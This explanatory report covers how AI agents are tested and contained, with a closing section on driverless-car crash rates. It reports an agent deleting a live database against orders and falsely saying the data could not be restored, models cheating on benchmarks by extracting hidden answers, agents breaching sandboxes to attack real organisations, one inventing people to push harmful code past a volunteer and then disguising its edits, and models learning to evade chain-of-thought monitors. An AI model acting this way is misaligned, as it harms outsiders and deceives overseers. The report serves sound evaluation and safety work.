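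Extra defences often look better in their developers' tests than against a determined opponent. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. This is a strong reason for containment. With the cap on refunds, for example, an attacker would gain little from the line in tiny print.

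### A deleted database

An AI agent can do serious damage even when no one is attacking it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose product writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. It ran commands that deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data, but he recovered the records himself.

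Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have exposed the weakness before release. Tests of severity would have shown that some of the agent's failures were irreversible, and tests with reworded requests would have shown whether it obeyed a ban on deleting data however the user phrased it. This is plausible, but they argued it after the event and did not test Replit's agent. A deletion that happens once in several thousand sessions would probably not appear in five runs of 26 tasks.

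Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate the database used for development from the live one. Keeping them separate contains the damage an agent can do, even if nobody ever finds out why this one ignored its instructions.

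## Why can a good test score mislead?

A clinic shopping for a billing agent will mostly see benchmark scores, because they are the cheapest evidence for a vendor to produce. Even an honestly reported score can mislead the clinic about how the agent will handle refunds. Several well-measured examples of this problem in 2026 involve language models and agents.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

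SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems. In each one, the model has to fix a real bug reported in a public software project. The fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests taken from the human programmer's original fix. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 candidate problems and removed those they thought were faulty. AI developers then quoted their scores on it when they launched new models.

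By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had almost stopped rising, moving only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six programmers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Most often, a hidden test required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, so a working fix would still fail.

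The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the audited problems, which a strong model kept failing and which were therefore more likely to be impossible. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 per cent of the full benchmark. Some of the 362 unaudited problems may have the opposite fault, a test so lax that a wrong fix passes, which an audit of failures would not find. If nobody can solve the 82 problems honestly, scores cannot go much above 84 per cent, so the slowdown may have come from the test rather than the models.

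Some of the answers had also leaked. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, and Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number. This proves that the models had seen some of the answers in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

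OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but by July it had withdrawn that advice too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the set. Human programmers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30 per cent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who checked the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. Part of the gap is probably because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

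Leading models had reached 80.3 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, according to OpenAI. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' stored history of changes.

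### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

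| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7 per cent.

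Only the standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between developers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the spread of a mismatched comparison, which TNW itself had published. It put Astra's 99.9 per cent, from a different harness, beside the 7.8 per cent that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard one. The fair figure for Astra is 62.7 per cent, its score on the standard harness.

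The higher score is still a real result, since any developer could build such a system with the same OpenAI features. The standard figure is better for comparing models, but the higher one may be more useful to a buyer who plans to use Astra with those features. The clinic, however, will be buying a model inside some vendor's harness, and neither figure measures that combination.

### Runs that cheat

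In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed what the secret tests would check.

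The estimated time horizon then depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of treating the cheating runs has a flaw. METR normally counts them as failures, but a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving the runs out would leave no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes would credit Sol with work it had not done. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest of the three resulting estimates would put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR did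 not accept any of the three as a reliable measurement.

A better method is to close the loophole and run the test again. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, did this with SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the fix in the project's history or on the web in 63 per cent of its successes. When Cursor blocked both, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Successes that involved lookups had made up about 55 points of the first score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks by itself. This is a second-hand report from one vendor about another, but it illustrates why cheating on a task is poor evidence that a model can't solve it.

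### Tests that a model recognises

If every patient in the billing agent's test is called Jane Doe, the agent may work out that no real money is involved. A model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, may behave differently from how it would in use. Researchers look for evaluation awareness in three ways.

The simplest way to check whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the user seemed to have a real need. They calculated the chance that a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. In each of the three companies' closed model families, the newest model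 scored highest.

These scores depend partly on how researchers set up the test. Li and colleagues found that every model they compared rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so the choice of real examples can change the ranking. A model may also recognise a test only when asked whether it is one.

The second method is to read the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". Reported rates vary widely. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. But in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models stayed below 5 per cent in every condition. These lower rates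 are weak evidence of a decline, because the later study used different models and a different kind of task.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the third method is to examine the network's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared this activity in six open-weight models when a prompt mentioned a real user and when it mentioned an AI evaluator. They used the difference to sort other prompts into tests and real conversations. At the best layer of each network, this worked clearly better than chance for all six models, although benchmark questions and real chats differ in many other ways that could make them easier to sort. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. A low rate of stated awareness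 therefore gives little assurance that a model does not recognise tests.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who made similar changes to the reasoning of open-weight models and found small effects at most. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which changing the internal signal of test awareness altered how often models complied with harmful requests. Awareness can affect behaviour in some models, but nobody yet has a general way to correct a test score for it. In one case described by Heidari and colleagues,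 an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

It is also unclear whether a test makes a model look better or worse than it is. A model may behave well because somebody is watching, or badly because it has inferred that a simulated action will hurt nobody. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour slightly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. But METR worries that if a later model showed much less of it, this could mean either that the model had improved or that it had learned to avoid detection.

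### Saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, defines *saturation* as the point at which a benchmark's scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models. Some recent benchmarks reached or neared saturation within months. OpenAI reports that leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5 per cent. By September, scores left much room for improvement only under the standard harness.

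Scores near a test's maximum are a nuisance for buyers but a bigger problem for safety rules. AI companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger precautions. A low score on a hard test is some evidence that a model is below a threshold. A score near the maximum cannot show this, because the model might be only just good enough for the test or far beyond it.

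METR faced this problem when it had to judge whether Sol had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework, because the higher estimates of Sol's time horizon were beyond what METR's tasks could measure. It concluded that Sol had not reached that level, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be right, but those scores were supplied by OpenAI, the company whose model METR was assessing.

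Faulty tasks can also make a score misleading. Anyone who took the plateau on SWE-bench Verified at face value could have concluded that models' programming ability was levelling off. When a score is checked against a safety threshold, such an underestimate is more dangerous than an inflated score, which is the main danger for the clinic.

### Repairs and their costs

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide recommends that testers inspect the tasks by hand, check for saturation and keep questions or answers private where they can. It covers automatic tests of models, mostly of their capabilities, but not tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards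 or trials with human users, so it leaves out much of what a clinic buying an agent would need. The UK AI Security Institute says in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

Private tasks are harder to leak, but experts have to write them, and outsiders cannot check them for faults. OpenAI and the LessWrong author could audit SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks were public. Two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW complained that OpenAI had not even published the number of questions in an internal test of Astra's hallucinations. Tasks also need to be replaced regularly, and new scores cannot be compared with older ones unless somebody runs the older models on the new tasks.

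Testers can also tune a harness or prompt until it suits the particular test questions. To prevent this, NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and only the rest for the final score. If the clinic had 1,000 test refunds, this would leave 200 to 300 for the final score. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would then rule out a failure rate above 1 to 1.5 per cent, instead of 0.3 per cent with all 1,000.

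Repeated runs show how much a score varies by chance, and the guide recommends several for each question. They can be expensive, as five runs of Astra at maximum effort in ARC's standard harness would cost about $130,000. They also don't correct for a broken task or a leaked answer, since a model that has memorised the fix may pass every time.

To catch cheating, somebody has to read the *transcripts*, the full records of what the model wrote and did. The guide tells testers to look especially at failed or odd runs, but a cheating run may look like an ordinary success, so they should also read a sample of the successful runs. A second model can scan thousands of transcripts if people check a sample of its verdicts. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a public leaderboard that combines automatic scanning with one shared harness for nine benchmarks. Checking the tasks takes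 even more human work. The programmers who reviewed the flagged part of SWE-Bench Pro made at least 1,430 separate assessments.

A field trial avoids many of these problems because the cases and users are real. But it is slow and may expose patients to errors. Pan and colleagues also warn that even a new prompt or tool can make the results out of date.

Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a good score, but they depend on the developer for access. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR warns the public not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

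### The case for keeping benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful because comparisons between systems often hold up better than the scores, as they did in the ImageNet retest. Astra leads Sol by 55 points on ARC-AGI-3 in the same harness, which is too large a gap to dismiss as noise. But a two-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro, where about 30 per cent of the tasks may be broken, could easily be due to chance.

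A saturated benchmark, which every leading model passes, still shows that those models can do that kind of task if the tasks were sound and the models did not cheat. Faults in benchmarks are also becoming easier to find, because AI agents can now inspect thousands of tests and transcripts that people would not have had time to read. People found many of the known faults by running the same tasks and comparing their findings, which they cannot do with a vendor's customer stories.

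The clinic could learn more from a small private benchmark than from any public one. It could take 300 past refund requests, remove the patients' names, have two clerks agree on the right answers, and run the agent on them in a copy of the payment system. This would not prove that the agent is safe to run unsupervised. But if the number of right answers fell from 290 in March to 270 after the supplier changed the model in April, the clinic would know something had gone wrong before any patient noticed.

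## Can an AI agent be kept inside its test environment?

If the clinic tests its billing agent on 300 old refund requests, the copied payment system must not be able to send real money. A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment for running or testing an agent. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real organisations and people outside their tests. The agents had to break through a sandbox's defences to do so in only one of the three main cases.

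### What a sandbox is made of

The core of a sandbox is usually a *virtual machine*, a software imitation of a computer that runs on a real one. The agent can delete every file on the virtual machine without affecting the clinic's computers. The tester can discard the machine after each run and start from a fresh copy.

Network limits control what the virtual machine can contact. A tester can cut it off completely, allow a short list of addresses or leave the whole internet open. The billing agent only needs to reach the copied payment system.

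The agent also needs *credentials*, such as passwords and digital keys, to use its tools. Each should give access only to what the task requires and should expire quickly, so that a leaked key stops working within a day. Even one wrong credential can defeat the other safeguards. For example, if somebody sets up the copied payment system with the clinic's live banking password, the test refunds will go to real patients.

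Testers also need a log of everything the agent does, stored where the agent cannot edit it, and a way to stop the test. Closing the agent's program may not be enough, because its credentials may still work and another copy may still be running. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, tells testers to try out their emergency shutdown and make sure operators can isolate systems when needed.

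An AI system that reads scans or a chatbot barely needs a sandbox, because its output usually has no effect until somebody acts on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, points out that unwanted behaviour appears during the many steps an agent takes towards a goal. If one route fails, the agent tries another, so it may find a gap in the sandbox that an ordinary program would never have reached.

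The problem is worst in tests of hacking skill, because an agent that is good at finding flaws in software may also find them in the software sandbox meant to contain it. OpenAI found in testing that GPT-6 Astra could break out of the sandbox that a web browser uses to keep harmful pages away from the rest of the computer.

An agent can also learn about the world outside its sandbox without escaping. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, a sandboxed agent identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite initial countermeasures.

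### Breached, misconfigured and relaxed

The three main incidents of 2026 often appear together in the news, but the isolation failed in a different way each time:

| Test | What happened to the isolation | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test, July | Breached: agents exploited an unknown flaw | Hugging Face and accounts on other online services |
| Anthropic's tests in a supplier's environment | Misconfigured: a supposedly sealed environment could reach the internet | Three organisations |
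| AISI's test, late July | Deliberately relaxed: AISI had switched internet access on | Real people, and a public software project |

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a service that connected their sandbox to the outside, and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the agents had retrieved answers to their benchmark from the site, according to The Indian Express. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the intrusion, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

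Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,006 runs of its hacking tests. In three cases, a Claude model reached the internet from an environment provided by Irregular, a private testing firm, and gained access to a real organisation's systems. The model had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access, so a real system looked to it like part of the exercise.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An internal research model, the newest of the three, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

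In August, OpenAI disclosed a similar case from its own work with Irregular. A made-up target in the exercise happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the website. Irregular traced its customers' cases to a single fault in one test scenario.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on two simulated networks, with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of the test environment to reach real systems. It had also switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, filters that block help with hacking. It did both to measure the most that the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test's scope.

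In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to press one of the project's volunteers into approving it. The volunteer refused. When somebody questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left accounts and instructions online for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. A sandbox therefore has to separate agents from one another as well as from outsiders. AISI found no evidence that harm resulted, but it admitted that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

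AISI's own mistakes explain some of this. In several runs, a faulty prompt implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules, and nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

People disagree about how much the models are to blame. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it hides the human decisions involved. The testers had asked the agents to hack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replies in effect that companies have enormous financial reasons to prevent such behaviour and still cannot, and that it has appeared at more than one company. These points can both be true. Mitchell's explains why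 the agents attacked something, but not why one of them invented people to deceive a volunteer outside the exercise.

Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. That is hard to believe of AISI, which has no model to sell and whose report mostly lists mistakes that AISI itself made.

### Why the two rates do not compare

Anthropic's three cases in 141,006 runs come to about 2 in 100,000, and AISI's 10 runs in 122 come to about 8 in 100. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that agents in AISI's test were about 4,000 times as likely to misbehave.

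The biggest difference is how many runs gave the agent a route to the outside. AISI had allowed internet access for its test. Most of Anthropic's runs presumably had no such route, so they don't show what a model would have done with one. If only 300 (an invented figure) of the 141,006 runs had used the faulty scenario, the rate among those would be 1 in 100.

The two organisations also counted different events. Anthropic's three cases are successful intrusions into real organisations. AISI counted any run with an action outside the scope of the test, including failed attempts. If AISI had counted only successful intrusions into real organisations, its count might be close to zero.

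AISI's 8 per cent is also an average over very different models. The report gives enough detail to separate them:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The same test with a different mix of models could have produced an overall rate anywhere from zero to about 20 per cent. The other five models had a clean record, but by the rule of three their rate as a group could still be as high as about 7 per cent. These figures assume that the runs were independent, which they were not, because some agents reused what an earlier one had left behind.

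A rate of 2 in 100,000 is still a concern when there are many runs. If each run independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of ending in a real intrusion, the chance of at least one in 141,006 runs is about 76 per cent.

### The same behaviour in a simulation

AISI later tested for this behaviour in simulations, measuring how often agents carried out unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks*, which put harmful code into software that other people will install. On 28 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

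This is a much better comparison than the one between Anthropic and AISI, because it comes from a single evaluation. OpenAI says its own tests show that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results can be true, because a model can break fewer rules overall and still break one kind more often. Astra is also a better hacker than its predecessors, which may explain part of the increase. An earlier model that tried just as often but got stuck sooner might have shown less of this behaviour.

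The simulations do not show how often Astra would attack real software, partly because of evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that a test with no observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### New controls

AISI stopped its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident and promised to make three changes before resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published by AISI on 1 October, reports that it had made all three with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and could resume most of its testing.

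The first change is that testers now have to justify internet access for each test instead of getting it by default. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the hacking tests. It has also introduced live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. Finally, test designers should now assume that a capable model may overstep, and they have to check that the intended solution works. AISI had good reason for that assumption before the incident. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), it had reported in July that every model in its hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests.

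Anthropic suspended the affected evaluations while it added safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its training, isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model and began monitoring sessions in which it uses tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI says its safeguards must now cover unauthorised action by the model itself as well as misuse by criminals, and must apply during development, not just before release. Irregular fixed its faulty scenario and described further work to document how it sets up tests and to recheck its environments.

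The Australian guidance followed on 12 November. It is for organisations that test agents with access to tools, credentials or networks, or with reduced safeguards. It recommends that testers first work out how an agent could misuse each of these, then limit its permissions and give it short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. It also advises against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

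The incidents of the summer support that warning. The prompt for Anthropic's models described the environment wrongly, and the prompt for AISI's agents left out the rules. Even a clear instruction may fail, as it did with Replit's agent. Testers often switch off built-in safeguards, and those that remain can hinder the victims of an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, their safeguards got in the way, so it used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

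The guidance does not cover agents in live use. The Directorate has separate advice for those, and the clinic would need it once its billing agent started work.

### Realism against isolation

AISI had let its agents use the internet because they needed to download tools and because a human attacker would have internet access too. An agent in a sealed sandbox cannot look up a manual or fetch a program, so it may fail at something it could easily do outside. In a test of whether a model is dangerous, that failure makes the model look safer than it is.

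An open test measures more of what the model can do, but it puts people who never agreed to take part at risk. The volunteer Mythos 5 tried to deceive had no contract with AISI and no warning that an agent under test might contact them.

Testers have options in between, such as copying the necessary websites and programs into the sandbox, or letting the agent read approved sites without posting on them. But copies go out of date, and testers have to guess in advance what the agent will need. Each permitted connection is also a possible way out, as OpenAI discovered in July. A complete simulation protects outsiders best, but its websites and people have to be convincing.

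A tester could also start by running the tasks in a sealed environment and reading the transcript of each failure. If an agent failed because it lacked a particular program, the tester could add that program and run the task again. This takes longer than giving every task internet access, but most tasks would probably never need a live connection. The hardest tasks to seal are those that test how an agent deals with strangers online, because a simulation can't fully reproduce those interactions.

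### Noticing an escape

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that companies quickly locked down their tests after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. Stronger containment is of limited use if nobody notices when an agent escapes.

The unsanctioned activity in AISI's test began on 25 July. General security monitoring, which had not been built for this purpose, raised the alert on the morning of 28 July. AISI then took only about an hour to stop the runs and isolate the machines. Anthropic's cases came to light in a later review, and two of the affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything. SC Media's commentary argues that buyers of such tests should be able to find out, months afterwards, whether a faulty configuration affected their runs. That requires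 a record of the version and settings used in each run.

A monitoring program can catch an agent earlier by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there, which could help it to evade such a monitor. The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI saw no sign of hidden reasoning inside ordinary text. It therefore does not show that Astra hides anything in normal use, but it makes a chain of thought with no signs of misbehaviour weaker evidence that an agent is acting as intended.

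The NCSC's position differs slightly from Verma's. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, said that detection after the fact would not be enough and called for real-time oversight and response plans. A monitor that can block an action would meet both concerns if it detects the action in time. The British government also wants organisations to identify and report serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

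In response to the more alarming headlines, the companies and the government have fairly pointed out that the systems tested differed from the products on sale. OpenAI said that its agents had broader capabilities than usual because the test was meant to measure them. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, noted that the public cannot get the versions that AISI tested. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, though how reassuring this is depends on how good the monitoring outside tests is.

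The reply is strongest for the classifiers, which might well have blocked some of the attacks. It doesn't address the harm an agent can do to outsiders during a test, and AISI warns that capable agents may also overstep when companies use them for internal research. The reply is even weaker for access to the outside world, because products often need that access to be useful. The clinic can keep its billing agent away from real money during the test, but the agent can't refund a patient until somebody connects it to the live payment system.

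## How safe are driverless cars?

A clinic can test a billing agent on a copy of its payment system, but a driverless taxi sooner or later has to drive among people. Its developer contains it by limiting its operating domain, the conditions in which it may drive. How much the car does within those limits depends on its level of automation. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body:

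| Level | What the car does | What the person in the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Sit in the driver's seat and take over when asked |
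| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Nothing |
| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | Nothing |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a research body funded by American car insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Level 2 systems are widely on sale, Level 3 systems are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist yet. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis at Level 4.

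A Level 4 car depends on its operating domain for part of its safety. Until the end of 2024, Waymo's cars did not use freeways without a human driver, which ruled out driverless crashes there. Some limits are harder to enforce. A map can mark every freeway, but it may not show a road that flooded an hour ago or a lane that a work crew has just closed, so the car has to recognise these itself.

### From a crash count to a crash rate

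Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But its fleet was growing fast, and drove about 5 million miles in Los Angeles without a human driver in 2024 and about 62 million in the following 18 months. A comparison with human drivers therefore has to start with crashes per mile.

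Companies file crash reports for driverless cars under the Standing General Order, which the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued in 2021. They must report crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Until June 2025, they had to include even the slightest contact, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

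Crash figures for human drivers come from police records, which are incomplete. NHTSA estimates that Americans do not report 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property and 32 per cent of those that injure somebody. Researchers can adjust the human injury-crash rate by dividing it by 0.68, since 68 recorded crashes probably mean about 100 actual ones. Alternatively, they can leave the police figures unchanged and remove from driverless-car companies' reports any incident that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

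Crash rates also depend on whether researchers count crashes or cars. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed cars. A taxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the human figure should count cars too. Waymo puts the national figures for 2022 at 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a taxi fleet with the lower figure would make it look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

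Finally, the human and driverless miles should come from similar roads. Researchers compare the taxis with human drivers in the same cities and leave out freeways if the taxis do not use them. Waymo also gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes percentages and differences, from which the approximate number of crashes follows:

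| Type of crash | Waymo | Average human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

These figures include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. Only the injury row has a correction for unreported human crashes, and without it the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. If human drivers also fail to report some of the crashes in the other two rows, Waymo's advantage there is larger than the table shows.

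The 95 per cent figure is the least certain because it rests on about three crashes. A fleet that averaged between 0.6 and 8.8 serious crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three, so the true reduction might be between 85 and 99 per cent. Waymo also waits for a police report before it classes a crash as serious, so each report that arrives late could lower the figure by almost two percentage points.

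Waymo has a stake in these results, but outsiders can check them. The crash counts come from reports that the company must file with the regulator, and anyone can download the data. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used the same method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles.

### An independent count

IIHS made its own comparison by a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies. Many were duplicates, leaving 977 separate incidents. The researchers then removed incidents that happened off public roads, occurred with the automation switched off or were not really crashes, which left 736 usable reports.

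They read the written account of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 159, of which 89 involved a Waymo car and 64 a Waymo car with no human driver. The driverless cars had covered 49.957 million miles, so their crash rate was

64 ÷ 49.957 = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers in the same urban areas had a rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower.

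The 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of 64 crashes is 49 to 82, or 0.99 to 1.64 per million miles. Even the upper figure is 60 per cent below the human rate, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

The results for individual cities are much less certain. In this table, the last column treats the human rate as exact and applies the same calculation to each city's crash count:

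| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

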